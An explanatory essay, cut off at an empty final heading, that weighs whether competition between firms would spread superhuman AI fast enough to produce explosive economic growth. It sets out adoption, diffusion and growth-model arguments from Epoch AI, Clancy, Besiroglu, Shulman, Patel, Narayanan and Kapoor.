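# Would competition between firms turn superhuman AI into unprecedentedly fast economic growth?

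## What the question asks and the terms it uses

Economists and AI researchers disagree about how much artificial intelligence could speed up economic growth. Epoch AI's *AI and Explosive Growth Redux* gives both ends of the range: the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add less than 2% to US output over ten years, while others think world output could grow by more than 30% every year. Some of that gap comes from different views of how capable AI will become. But even people who assume superhuman AI disagree about whether competition between firms would turn it into growth faster than any on record. Superhuman AI here means AI that does most economically valuable work better and more cheaply than skilled people.

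Suppose an accountancy firm with a hundred staff, like all its rivals, could rent AI that did nearly all of their work better and for less money. Renting the AI and reorganising around it would lower the firm's costs and let it cut its fees. If it held back, it might lose clients to a rival that cut fees instead. If the same thing happened among insurers, architects, hauliers and software houses, the country could produce each service with far fewer hours of human work. National output would climb if the freed people and money went into producing more, but the example of one firm can't show how fast.

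The argument from the firm to the national figure has four links:

1. Firms adopt the AI quickly.
2. The adopters displace the firms that do not.
3. This happens across most of the economy.
4. Total output then grows at an unprecedented rate.

Each link can fail while the others hold. The partners may rent the AI but leave their procedures, billing and sign-offs unchanged. Clients may stay with the accountant they have known for twenty years even when a rival is cheaper. Courts, state schools and the only hospital in a district have few competitors, so a good part of the economy may never face pressure from rivals. Output may also grow less than expected even if the technology does everything its makers hoped, because when a sector becomes vastly more productive, its prices can fall so far that it makes up only a small share of the total. Farming, for example, made up most of the economy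 in many pre-industrial societies and now makes up 1–2% of US output.

The first two links can partly substitute for each other. A sector can change without any firm going bankrupt if every firm adopts AI within a year. If only a handful adopt it, the change depends almost entirely on how fast they can take customers from the rest.

### Output, productivity, adoption and diffusion

Output is the quantity of goods and services an economy produces. Gross domestic product (GDP) measures a country's output, and gross world product measures the whole world's. The figures in this debate are "real", meaning that statisticians have removed the effect of price changes.

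Productivity is output per unit of input, so it can rise sharply while output stays the same. If the hundred accountants used to prepare 10,000 tax returns a year, and ten of them now prepare the same number with AI, output per worker has risen tenfold but the firm's output hasn't changed. Total factor productivity, which is output per unit of all measured inputs combined, has risen less than tenfold because the rented AI is also an input. For the country to become much richer, the other ninety people have to produce something useful elsewhere, or the cheaper service has to attract many more customers.

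Adoption also differs from diffusion. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use adoption for the decision of one person, team or firm to use a technology, and diffusion for the wider social process through which its use spreads. Diffusion of a disruptive technology may require changes to the structure of firms, to social norms and to laws. An accountancy firm can adopt AI in an afternoon by buying subscriptions, but rebuilding the firm so that ten people can do the work of a hundred is part of diffusion and may take years. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects rapid change, objects in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious users, when the most aggressive ones will set the speed. It is reasonable to expect aggressive users to set the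 speed in a competitive market, provided that the second link holds and they can grow at the expense of the others.

### How fast growth must be to count as explosive

Researchers use the term explosive growth for growth about ten times faster than in today's rich economies, but they do not all apply the same test. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, require inflation-adjusted world output in some year to exceed 130% of its highest level in any earlier year. Growth that only recovers lost output therefore does not count. If a disaster halved world output and a recovery then raised it by 40% in a year, output would still be 30% below its earlier peak, and that year would not qualify.

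In *The Great Inflection?*, a written debate from 2023, Clancy and Besiroglu define unprecedentedly fast growth as at least ten times the annual rate of the past century, sustained for at least a decade. Matt Clancy, an economist who studies innovation, starts from growth in income per person of about 2% a year, which gives a threshold of 20%. Ten years at that rate would bring about as much growth as ninety years at 2%. Much of the difference between this threshold and one of 30% comes from the starting figure. Total output in rich economies has grown by about 3% a year, faster than income per person because the population has also grown, and ten times that is 30%.

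Duration matters as much as the rate. If the world economy doubled in two years and then went back to its old pace, it would grow by about 41% in each of those two years. That would pass Erdil and Besiroglu's test but fail the other one. Fifteen years of 20% growth would fail Erdil and Besiroglu's test but pass the other.

People mostly compare these thresholds with American and East Asian history. The Stanford economist Charles Jones points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) that US income per person has grown by roughly 2% a year for 150 years, a period that included electrification, the internal combustion engine, antibiotics and the internet. China, Hong Kong, Singapore and South Korea have at times grown by around 10% a year, but they were catching up and could import methods and machines that richer countries had already developed. Countries at the technological frontier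 have nobody to copy, so the world as a whole could grow that fast only if the frontier itself moved.

| Growth per year | Income after ten years | Time to double | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.2 times | 35 years | US income per person since the 1870s |
| 10% | 2.6 times | 7 years | East Asian catch-up growth |
| 20% | 6.2 times | 4 years | Threshold in Clancy and Besiroglu, as Clancy works it out |
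| 30% | 13.8 times | under 3 years | Threshold in Erdil and Besiroglu |

Someone who earns $50,000 today and whose pay keeps up with average income would earn about $61,000 after ten years of 2% annual growth, $130,000 at 10%, and $690,000 at 30%.

Clancy and Tamay Besiroglu, then a researcher at the institute Epoch AI, draw opposite lessons from the history of growth. Clancy stresses that electricity, industrial chemistry and computers each remade daily life yet barely changed the American growth rate. Besiroglu looks further back, to the rise in world growth from well under 1% a year before the Industrial Revolution to about 3% after it, which means an acceleration of roughly this size has happened before. Neither precedent fits very well. None of the technologies on Clancy's list could replace human labour in all kinds of work, as superhuman AI is assumed to do. The Industrial Revolution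 took generations to raise growth rates, while the claim is that AI would do so within years or a few decades.

Besiroglu and Clancy both estimated the chance of explosive growth assuming that AI can do most or all of the tasks people now do. Besiroglu put it at 65% and Clancy at 10–20%. Because both made this assumption, the gap cannot come from a disagreement about how capable AI will become.

### A one-time rise or lasting faster growth

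Economists distinguish a level effect, a one-time rise in output, from a growth effect, a lasting rise in output's growth rate. Besiroglu gives an example of a level effect in Hear This Idea's interview *Tamay Besiroglu on Explosive Growth from AI*. If the world's population suddenly doubled while the rates of population growth and technical progress stayed the same, output would jump because there would be twice as many workers, but it would then grow no faster than before.

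Level effects can be tiny or enormous. Software accounts for about 2% of US GDP, and Jones calculates that an infinite supply of it would make the country only about 2% richer, because everything else people need would be just as scarce. Erdil and Besiroglu, by contrast, give an example in which AI can cheaply do 90% of the economy's tasks. People and equipment move into the remaining 10%, and output rises a hundredfold, even though the tasks are complementary, meaning that they depend on one another and the slowest limits total output.

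Whether a hundredfold rise counts as explosive depends on how long it takes. Growth would average just over 29% a year if the rise took eighteen years, but less than 10% if it took fifty. Erdil and Besiroglu concede that long delays are possible and consider this their weakest argument for explosive growth. The example also assumes practically unlimited AI labour on the automated tasks, but by their 2023 estimate, all the world's computing hardware could run at most 100 million simulated workers.

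A lasting effect on growth requires a self-reinforcing process. Labour does not provide one today, because a rich country cannot turn extra output into extra adults. Computing power is an accumulable input, meaning one that can expand as people invest output in it. Firms could spend their earnings on chips, run more AI workers on them, and spend the larger earnings on more chips. Growth models differ on how far that loop would run. More research alone may not be enough. A one-time increase in research effort raises the long-run stock of ideas but not its long-run growth rate, as Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) note in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from the research institute of the AI company Anthropic.

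Competition between firms could spread AI through the economy very quickly, concentrating a level effect into a few years of exceptionally fast growth. But rapid adoption alone would not keep growth high once every firm had caught up.

### Superhuman at desk work, or at all work

"Better than skilled people at most work" can mean that the AI does anything a person can do at a computer, or that it also controls robots that can lay bricks, repair pipes and nurse patients. Writers switch between these meanings in many arguments, and the growth figures change a great deal when they do.

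Epoch AI's *Consequences of Automating Remote Work* deals with the first reading. Its author had a language model classify the tasks in a US government database of occupations, and found that people could do about 34% of them remotely. The five most important tasks could all be done remotely in only 13% of occupations, so AI limited to remote work would take over parts of many jobs but all of relatively few. The author then assumed that AI would multiply the supply of remote work by a factor of 100 to 1,000, and that about half of the displaced workers would move into other tasks. The result depends on the elasticity of substitution between remote and in-person work, which measures how easily one can replace the other. At an elasticity of 0.5, substitution is difficult and US output roughly doubles, which is just over 7% growth a year if it takes a decade. At 10, substitution is easy and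 output grows more than tenfold, or more than 25% a year over the same period. The author thinks the second case is more likely.

Jones's numbers are much lower. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) reports one of Jones's illustrations, in which AI replaces all cognitive labour, assumed to be half of all inputs to the economy, and GDP rises by 19%. If that took ten years, it would add less than two percentage points to annual growth. Estimates for nearly the same technology therefore include a 19% rise, a doubling and a tenfold rise. Differences in the assumed share of desk work cannot explain this spread, since Jones gives it the larger share and gets the smallest gain. The gain depends far more on how well abundant thinking can substitute for scarce physical labour, machines and materials.

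Korinek and colleagues also leave out rapid progress in robotics. In the most extreme of their three scenarios, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and US growth reaches 15% a year. They do not estimate how likely this scenario is. That growth rate is several times the highest the modern United States has sustained, but below both thresholds for explosive growth.

If AI can also do physical work, human labour could stop limiting output. Besiroglu puts pay for labour at 65–70% of world output, and Clancy observes that most tasks today require someone to do something in the physical world. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes how capable robots could build and run factories and power plants that produce more robots, so that these facilities could double in number many times without waiting for human workers. Restrepo (2025), an economist at Yale, assumes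 that computing power can do all economically valuable work and concludes that output would then grow as fast as computing power. Land, energy and raw materials would remain scarce on either reading.

The two readings also differ at the first link, adoption. An accountancy firm can get AI for desk work over an internet connection, while a builder has to wait for robots to be manufactured. Even the AI Futures Project accepts that industrial uses face more barriers when they require robots and refitted factories. The wait might be short, though, because AI that was superhuman only at desk work could design the machines and direct the people who build them. Firms would have a strong reason to pay for this, since manual work would by then be the expensive part of almost everything they sold.

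## The case that competition would spread superhuman AI quickly

People who expect superhuman AI to spread quickly usually accept that earlier technologies spread slowly. They think AI would escape the causes of that delay, because a firm could use it much as it uses a skilled employee. Their case draws on several writers, some of whom disagree about when such AI will arrive, and it has five premises:

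1. AI that replaces or multiplies skilled labour is worth far more to a firm than earlier technologies were, so delay costs more.
2. AI that works like a person can take over existing jobs, so a firm does not have to redesign itself first.
3. The most aggressive users set the speed of adoption, whatever the most cautious ones do.
4. Firms that hold back lose customers, so adopters can make most of a sector's sales while most firms still hold back.
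5. AI can do much of the work of fitting AI into firms, and it can run new firms where the old ones refuse to change.

The argument depends mostly on whether the AI is easy to use and whether slow firms lose customers, because these determine whether nearly every firm adopts at once or a few have to outgrow the rest. A large payoff gives slow firms a reason to hurry, but it doesn't shorten a reorganisation that takes ten years.

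### What a firm would lose by waiting

In the debate between Clancy and Besiroglu, Besiroglu explains why earlier automation did not speed up American growth. Each earlier technology took over a small part of production, brought a modest gain, and required many expensive changes elsewhere at the same time. With AI that can do everything a person can, he argues, firms could automate large numbers of tasks at once. He makes a strong assumption about capability, which is that AI could run companies, including all the strategic planning, and design and carry out scientific experiments.

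Suppose the accountancy firm with a hundred staff pays each of them $100,000 a year. Software that reads receipts might save 2.5% of their time, worth $250,000 a year, and the firm would lose little by waiting while its rivals found the software's faults. AI that did all the work for a fifth of the payroll would save $8 million a year. If the firm waited, it would forgo that saving, and once rivals had adopted the AI and cut their fees, it might be unable to cover its costs by charging the same.

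The cost of AI labour is uncertain. Erdil and Besiroglu start from an estimate that the human brain performs about a thousand trillion operations a second. They calculate that the chips and electricity for an equally powerful AI worker would cost about $15,000 at 2023 prices. The highest estimates for the brain are ten times larger, which would raise the cost to $150,000. The calculation also leaves out robots and the effect of a surge in demand on chip prices. But the price of computing was halving about every two and a half years.

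The independent researcher Carl Shulman makes a similar comparison using a single chip in a 2024 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*. Nvidia's H100 then sold for about $30,000, and Shulman thinks its processing power is close to that of a brain, although it has less memory. Someone who earns $100 an hour makes $30,000 in 300 hours, or seven and a half working weeks. He concedes that a rapid expansion would make chips more expensive, because manufacturers would have to recover the cost of their factories sooner. TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker, had revenue of about $70 billion in 2022 and owned plant and equipment worth about $100 billion. Shulman thinks buyers could afford much higher chip prices, given what skilled people earn.

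Erdil and Besiroglu argue that the value at stake is orders of magnitude greater than that of any other recent innovation they can think of. They therefore compare the incentive to adopt AI to the incentive to acquire nuclear weapons, which have spread despite arms control, rather than to the weaker incentive to use nuclear power. Their comparison is mainly about governments, which would also gain a military advantage from AI.

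Clancy replies persuasively that wages and research spending have risen enormously since 1900, giving firms an ever larger incentive to automate, yet American growth has stayed at about 2%. A larger incentive alone has therefore not been enough to speed up growth, though historical data can show whether it at least speeds up adoption. The objection does not apply to Besiroglu's other claim, that firms could automate many tasks at once, but that claim depends on how easily they could use the AI.

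### Taking on AI as a firm takes on staff

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, argues that AI workers would be easier to bring into a firm than new human employees. A new employee needs months to learn how the firm works, while an AI worker could read all of the firm's Slack messages and shared files within minutes and acquire whatever its other AI workers had already learned.

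Hiring is also a gamble, much like buying in what economists call a lemons market, where buyers can't tell good products from bad ones before they pay. A firm that found one good AI worker could run more copies of it. Erdil and Besiroglu make the same point about developers, who can copy their best system, while employers of people must choose from applicants who vary widely in skill and conscientiousness.

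Companies hire people all the time despite these costs, so Patel expects them to take on AI labour much faster. Knowledge workers together earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, and he thinks companies would willingly spend trillions a year on AI that could do the same work.

Patel also quotes Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, who answers people who expect slow integration by pointing to skilled, experienced and entrepreneurial immigrants, who join an economy immediately. Byrnes says that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will be able to do whatever makes this possible. A hospital doesn't redesign its wards when a surgeon arrives from abroad, because the surgeon already knows how to work in a hospital. An immigrant who starts a business doesn't need an employer to decide anything. The comparison therefore addresses two common causes of delay, that nobody in a firm knows how to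 use a new technology and that its managers don't choose to use it.

The comparison with immigrants is imperfect. Many foreign doctors and lawyers wait years for a licence, and AI could face the same wait or an outright ban. A more serious problem is that the easiest ways to adopt AI change the firm least. If the accountancy firm gives AI the job of one junior accountant, it saves one salary. The AI might finish a tax return in a minute, but the return would still wait three days for a partner to sign it. To benefit from the speed, the firm would have to change how partners review work, and perhaps how many partners it has. Patel and Byrnes make a strong case that firms could replace individual workers quickly, but the much larger gains in the argument about stakes may require the kind of reorganisation that their comparison assumes is unnecessary.

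Both of them also assume that AI can learn on the job. Patel gives the example of a biologist who had to tell macrophages, a kind of immune cell, from similar-looking dots on a slide. An AI researcher told her that training a model to do it would be easy. Patel replies that nobody would build a separate training process for every such task in every laboratory when a person can learn it from a few corrections. He defines AGI roughly as AI that could fully automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs, and he takes the slow adoption of existing models as evidence that they fall short of it.

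Clancy points out that much of what people know at work isn't recorded in any database, so even an AI that can learn like a person might have to learn a job at the pace of a human apprentice. Copying would greatly reduce this delay, because one AI could learn the job and share what it learned with all the others. It would help less with knowledge specific to a single firm, such as which client's figures are unreliable.

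### What the boldest users can change

The AI Futures Project developed its claim about aggressive users in reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, who had examined about fifty uses of software to predict people's behavior, including for decisions about criminal risk and insurance. Most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. Narayanan and Kapoor also cited a hospital tool that missed two thirds of sepsis cases, and concluded that safety concerns keep adoption slow where mistakes can do serious harm.

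In the summer of 2025, the AI Futures Project replied that this evidence came from an older kind of AI, which institutions had to buy. A hospital would have to hold meetings, pay millions of dollars, have specialists connect the tool to its systems, and train its doctors. Doctors could start using language models without any of that. The group cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. People often used these systems against company policy. They also tolerated glaring failures. Millions kept asking questions of Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, after it called itself "MechaHitler".

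These figures are good evidence that individuals will use AI without waiting for their institutions, but much weaker evidence that the institutions will change. A doctor who asks ChatGPT to check a treatment plan may treat patients better, but the hospital still employs the same doctors and sees about as many patients. The 76% also includes doctors who rarely used it. The AI Futures Project answers that hours of use are a poor measure of importance, since the average person spends only a few minutes a week on Amazon. That is fair for a single important decision, but replacing most of an accountancy firm's labour would take a great many hours of AI work.

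This premise assumes less about AI's capability than the other four, because people already use AI that makes obvious mistakes. It is strongest where a few organisations can change the outcome for everyone. The AI Futures Project focuses mainly on AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies face little regulation, understand the technology better than anyone, and can use their newest models as soon as they exist. The group expects them to use AI to build better AI, then use that AI to overcome obstacles elsewhere, for example by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape. In 2025 the US Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI companies.

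National output depends on far more organisations than these. If the boldest 5% of accountancy firms became ten times as productive but still served only 5% of clients, most accountancy would go on as before.

### How most of a market could change while most firms do not

In Offsetting Behaviour's *Recursive technology, non-recursive adoption, and Schumpeterian displacement* (2026), the economist Eric Crampton considers how such firms could gain a much larger market share. He was responding to the trading firm Citadel Securities, which had argued that AI may improve itself rapidly while its use still follows the usual S-curve, growing slowly at first, then fast, then slowly again as the remaining users gain less from it. Crampton agrees that institutions adopt slowly, and mentions that very productive and quite unproductive firms coexist in the same industries, which suggests that laggards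 often survive.

He asks whether they would still tolerate them if the gap became large enough. If not, new firms could overtake slow institutions, and adoption could be much higher when weighted by market share than when measured by counting workers or firms. He offers this tentatively, saying "I dunno" before giving an example.

How quickly competition spreads AI depends heavily on how fast the adopters grow. Suppose five of a hundred equal firms adopt AI in a market of constant size. If those five double their sales every year, their share of the market rises from 5% to 80% in four years, even if no other firm ever adopts AI. If their sales grow by 10% a year, reaching 80% takes about 29 years. Better firms displace worse ones in both cases, so past rates of displacement matter more here than the general principle.

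Superhuman AI might make the faster case more likely. An accountancy firm of a hundred people that wants to double in size today has to recruit and train another hundred, whereas one staffed by AI could rent more computing power. It would still have to win clients who are content with their present accountant, and it would keep its advantage only until its rivals copied it. Patel expects competition between AI companies to stay fierce, with the leading three changing places every month or so. If he is right, a firm that was slow to adopt AI could rent AI as good as its rival's whenever it chose. Its managers might do so as soon as clients began to leave, in which case the threat of displacement would spread AI even if few firms were displaced.

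Small firms can only take over work that customers are free to move, and Crampton's example shows how this limits the argument. He thought the charts that the writer and researcher Aella had quickly produced with Anthropic's model Claude were better than anything Stats NZ, New Zealand's statistics agency, had published. But Stats NZ is a government body, so it does not lose its budget when people prefer someone else's charts.

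### AI managers, new firms and the supply of AI labour

The remaining premise is that the people who would have to approve and organise all this would not hold it back. In the 80,000 Hours interview, host Rob Wiblin suggests that companies may refuse to let AI make decisions, in which case human chief executives would slow down everything beneath them. Shulman replies that managers' high pay makes management one of the most profitable places to use AI. Shareholders would earn more from companies that used AI to manage, and companies that refused might go bankrupt. If the law required a human decision, he expects a person would sign whatever the AI recommended, as politicians and executives already sign documents their staff have written.

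Wiblin then describes how slow adoption could become fast. In 2024 managers were a bottleneck because they had to work out where AI was useful and how to fit it into their organisations. Once AI is better at management than they are, a firm can give it that work too. Shulman agrees that this is very important. On this view, several years of disappointing adoption would be weak evidence about what happens afterwards. If managers refused to adopt AI, a founder could start a rival firm with AI staff and no old procedures to replace.

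This requires the most capability. To reorganise the accountancy firm, an AI would have to be better than experienced managers at finding out how the work is really done, which often differs from the written procedure, and at persuading partners to accept a plan under which some of them might lose their jobs. If it were superhuman at accountancy but mediocre at handling people, the partners would still set the pace. A new firm would avoid the internal politics but would start without clients or a reputation.

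Shulman thinks people underestimate how much inputs would grow. He expects the world to go from millions of scientists, engineers and entrepreneurs to the equivalent of billions and then trillions. He bases his upper limit for the Earth on sunlight. About 200,000 trillion watts reach the top of the atmosphere, and capturing 5–10% of that would give every person alive roughly a million watts. The human brain runs on 20 watts and the whole body on about 100. If machines became as efficient as biology, each person's share could power 50,000 brains' worth of AI labour or 10,000 human-sized robots.

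One of those AI workers, running day and night and valued at $100 an hour, would do $876,000 worth of work a year at today's wages. Fifty thousand of them would do nearly $44 billion worth, which Shulman rounds up to more than $50 billion. As he recognises, skilled work would lose most of its price long before it became so plentiful, so the figure indicates how much work the AIs would do, not how much income they would generate.

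The supply of AI labour would start low. Shulman reckons that ten million new H100s a year would add only about 0.1% to the thinking capacity of eight billion people. While computing power is scarce, it should go to the work that pays best, such as AI research, management, engineering, medicine and law. Accountants, and anyone whose work pays less than theirs, might have to wait or pay a high price. Competition to buy AI labour could therefore delay its spread until chip production caught up, even if every firm was ready to use it.

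### With AI that can only do desk work

Much of the argument would still hold if AI could do only desk work, but the total gain would be smaller. Erdil and Besiroglu's model of partial automation gives an idea of how much smaller. In the model, f is the share of tasks that AI cannot do, and ρ measures how well tasks substitute for one another, with negative values meaning that tasks are complements. If AI labour is unlimited on all the other tasks, output rises by a factor of f raised to the power (1 − ρ)/ρ. When ρ is −1 (an elasticity of substitution of 0.5), this factor is 1/f². One factor of 1/f comes from the unlimited AI labour, and the other comes from moving people and equipment into the remaining tasks.

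With a tenth of tasks left to people, this gives the hundredfold rise in Erdil and Besiroglu's example. If AI took over only the 34% of tasks that Epoch AI's study found people could do remotely, f would be 0.66 and output would rise about 2.3 times. The pressure would vary widely between firms. An accountancy firm does almost entirely desk work, so waiting would cost it almost as much as before. A builder would save on estimates and paperwork but still have to pay bricklayers.

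Patel's onboarding argument would be almost unaffected, since he is writing about knowledge work done by a worker who learns from messages and files. The boldest users would also keep most of their influence in AI research and government offices. Displacement would weaken more, because some firms need more than AI to expand. An insurer that used AI well could take on a million new customers by renting more of it, but a haulier with a superb AI dispatcher could grow only as fast as it could buy lorries and hire drivers.

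Shulman expects a period like this anyway. AI would start by handling management and technical problems and directing people in the physical work. Robots would take over that work as factories produced enough of them. Industrial robots cost about $50,000 to $100,000 in 2024, and he thinks a robot with good enough control software could replace several factory workers and pay for itself in well under a year.

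### How the authors' views have changed

Several people who made these arguments have since changed their minds about when such AI will arrive, but much less about what firms would do with it. In December 2025, Patel expected AGI in a decade or two, and thought AI might need another five to ten years to learn on the job as well as people do. By 13 November 2026, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expected AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030. He now believed AI would soon automate AI research and compress years of progress into a single year.

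Patel did not conclude that existing models already had the abilities his onboarding argument requires. Eleven days later, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he said that AI was still worse than people at almost everything and that its weak learning abilities limited its usefulness at work. He said GPT-6 could solve Millennium Prize problems, among the most famous in mathematics, but could not be his video editor.

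In 2023, Erdil and Besiroglu gave roughly even odds that widespread automation and explosive growth would come by the end of the century. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *AGI is still 30 years away*, they expected this no earlier than 2045 and thought an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, was implausible, but they still expected the economy to double every year after full automation. By then they had founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, and the podcast's host, Dwarkesh Patel, had invested in it, so all three had a financial interest in the idea.

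Erdil has since moved to Google DeepMind and now expects full automation sooner than he did. According to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), his median estimate is 2040, and he puts the chance of an intelligence explosion within three years at 10–20%. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts it above 50%.

The difference in dates affects how fast AI would spread after it became superhuman. If Erdil's median is right, firms will have had over a decade to reorganise around weaker systems, and could adopt the last improvements as routine upgrades. If Kokotajlo is right, firms will still have most of their present staff and procedures when superhuman AI arrives, and rapid adoption will depend much more on whether the AI can do the reorganising.

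## The case that organisations would set the pace

Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, so they expect large effects. But in their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that those effects will take decades to arrive, because a new technology makes people much more productive only after they and their organisations have changed how they work. Most of their evidence comes from desk work, but the argument also covers AI that controls vehicles or robots.

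### Four stages at different speeds

"AI as Normal Technology" divides the path from a new AI method to a changed economy into four stages. It uses "innovation" to mean only the development of products based on a method.

| Stage | An example from accountancy | What takes the time |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | A laboratory trains a model that can reason about tax law | Research and experiments |
| Innovation | A software company builds a product that prepares tax returns | Finding and fixing failures in real use |
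| Adoption | A firm buys the product and its staff start using it | Learning, and caution about mistakes |
| Diffusion | Firms change who reviews returns, how they charge and whom they hire | Agreement among people who may lose from the change |

Later stages also supply information that earlier ones need. *Lab vs. Life*, an essay that Narayanan and Kapoor reviewed in draft, illustrates this with two AI systems. After three hours of practice against itself, AlphaZero was better at chess than any human in history. Waymo's self-driving cars took about twenty years to develop, because engineers had to test each version on real roads, where mistakes can kill people.

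In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor explain why diffusion is the hardest stage to predict. Individuals change their habits slowly but fairly steadily, whereas legal and structural reforms need many parties to act together and may stall. Air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the obvious cost. But airlines can't switch to a rival air traffic controller, whereas an accountancy firm that used such outdated technology would probably have lost its clients.

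### Why a better model would leave the limit in place

Part of the argument is about how AI becomes capable. In a 2025 conversation, *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Narayanan told Ajeya Cotra, then an adviser at the funder Open Philanthropy, that AI will often have to learn to handle unusual cases by doing real tasks inside real organisations. Firms also keep valuable knowledge secret. The AI Futures Project replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months of irregular practice, so AI that learned as efficiently as a person wouldn't need decades of road tests. The reply succeeds if AI is already superhuman, because such AI must have learned its work somehow.

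The rest of the argument concerns obstacles outside the AI. Suppose the accountancy firm's staff spend nine hours preparing each tax return and a partner spends one hour reviewing it. AI that did all the preparation would cut the human work from ten hours to one, but a model a thousand times faster would still leave that one hour. To reduce it, the firm would have to change the review, and the partners, their insurer and the tax authority might all have a say in that. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore say that their argument holds however fast AI methods improve. The firm would still become ten times as productive before the review limited further gains, provided the partners trusted the AI with all nine hours of preparation.

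Narayanan and Kapoor expect firms to keep people in charge mainly for commercial reasons. They think poorly controlled AI would make too many errors to be good business, so a growing share of human work would consist of instructing and supervising AI. This reason gets weaker as AI improves. Once the AI made fewer mistakes than the person checking it, the check would cost money and catch little, and a rival that dropped it could charge less, though law or habit might still keep the check in place.

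Narayanan and Kapoor have also said when their view would no longer apply. In November 2025 they published a joint statement in *Asterisk*, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, with three of the people who wrote *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario of rapid change. All five agree that "strong AGI" would not be a normal technology if someone developed and deployed it within a decade. They define it as AI that can do virtually everything people can, at least as well as the best of them, but faster and more cheaply. That goes slightly beyond the superhuman AI assumed here.

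This concession covers only AI that organisations have already deployed, and leaves open how long deployment would take. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that a laboratory alone could build such AI. They think it would have to develop through use in the world, in which case firms would have done much of their reorganising by the time it was superhuman. They expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years. Their forecast of slow change is therefore partly about what AI will be able to do, so anyone who assumes superhuman AI can rely only on the part about organisations.

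### Evidence from high-stakes decisions

Narayanan and Kapoor examined about 50 tools that help institutions make decisions about individuals by predicting, for example, whether someone will commit a crime or whether a child is at risk of abuse. Most of the tools use regression, a decades-old method, on a few hand-picked facts about each person. Few use more complex machine learning, and none uses a transformer, the design behind modern language models. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute much of the delay in adopting newer methods to safety, because developers can't easily foresee how a complicated model will behave in every situation.

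The medical software company Epic made the tool that missed two thirds of sepsis cases. The tool had seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed those cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Hospitals therefore have good reason to distrust a developer's own tests. But this is poor evidence that hospitals are slow to adopt new tools, since they had given their doctors a faulty one.

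The survival of regression is better evidence that organisations are slow to change, but agencies may have kept it because they lose little by doing so, if complex models predict a person's future hardly any better. In neither example is the new product far better than the old one, as superhuman AI would be. The New Lines Institute (2026) predicts more broadly that machine learning will continue to have a sharply limited effect on production because it is so hard to use where failures would harm people. That forecast, too, depends on AI remaining unreliable.

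The AI Futures Project replied that these were the most cautious users. It cited doctors and lawyers, along with surveys in which 62% of programmers used AI for coding and 51% of government employees used AI at least several times a week. It attributed this use to AI being general and humanlike enough for a lawyer to consult much as they would a paralegal.

In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor reply that such figures include many mundane uses. An American Medical Association survey found that most doctors used AI, but it counted transcribing dictated notes as a use. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% in 2023. Narayanan and Kapoor consider that a sensible use, because even unreliable AI can help catch errors. They think malpractice liability, professional codes and medical device regulation deter doctors from leaving the decision to AI.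 The share asking for second opinions may well have risen since 2024, but a count of users is still weak evidence of how much of their work they have handed over to AI.

### When staff use AI without their employer

An organisation reorganises production when it changes who does what, how many people it employs or how much it can supply. Most of the informal use by doctors and lawyers falls well short of that. Secrecy makes reorganisation harder still. A lawyer who drafts contracts with AI against company policy may finish by three, then spend the remaining time on better work or go home early. But the firm can't use the saved time to cut its fees or accept more clients if it doesn't know about it.

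*How Organizations Use AI* (2026), a study of firms' use of ChatGPT, concludes that adoption is only the beginning of deployment and that firms are still learning where AI belongs in their work. Adopters vary substantially in the share of staff who use AI, how intensively those staff use it, and which tasks they give it.

*The Deployment Wall* (2026) draws on the idea of absorptive capacity, an organisation's ability to recognise, take in and apply outside knowledge. It argues that since firms can now rent much the same models, differences in their results must come from differences in this ability. An accountancy firm with tidy records and clear procedures could start handing work to a model almost at once, but a firm where each partner kept files differently would have to sort them out first.

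Superhuman AI could do some of that sorting, and informal use should make it easier, because staff who have worked with a chatbot for two years know roughly what it can do. But managers still have to decide what the firm will do differently, and some may have good reason to delay that decision.

### Why faster progress need not mean faster deployment

Citadel Securities' *The 2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), a February note by Frank Flight, gave investors a version of the same argument. It responded to a fictional scenario of mass job losses, and Crampton was in turn responding to it. The note concludes that "recursive capability does not imply recursive adoption". It relies mainly on the S-curve that Crampton accepted, and adds that integration costs and new regulation slow the spread of a technology.

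Citadel Securities' point about S-curves is a useful correction to anyone who infers the speed of adoption from a chart of AI progress. But an S-curve has no fixed length. A technology could follow one whether it took three years or forty to spread from 5% to 95% of firms. Citadel Securities' prediction of slow deployment depends on the obstacles being large compared with what firms would gain by overcoming them, and the S-curve is not evidence that they are.

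The note also describes a limit that doesn't depend on managers' habits. If chips were scarce, as Shulman's estimates also imply they would be, firms would stop replacing people wherever computing cost more than wages. But high prices would encourage manufacturers to build more chips, so a shortage is a weaker reason to expect decades of delay than the difficulty of reorganising.

The note compares superhuman AI with Microsoft Office, which many people feared would replace office workers but which made them more useful. Office still needed someone to decide what a letter should say and type it, whereas superhuman AI, by assumption, could do both.

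### Why AI would not do away with bureaucracy

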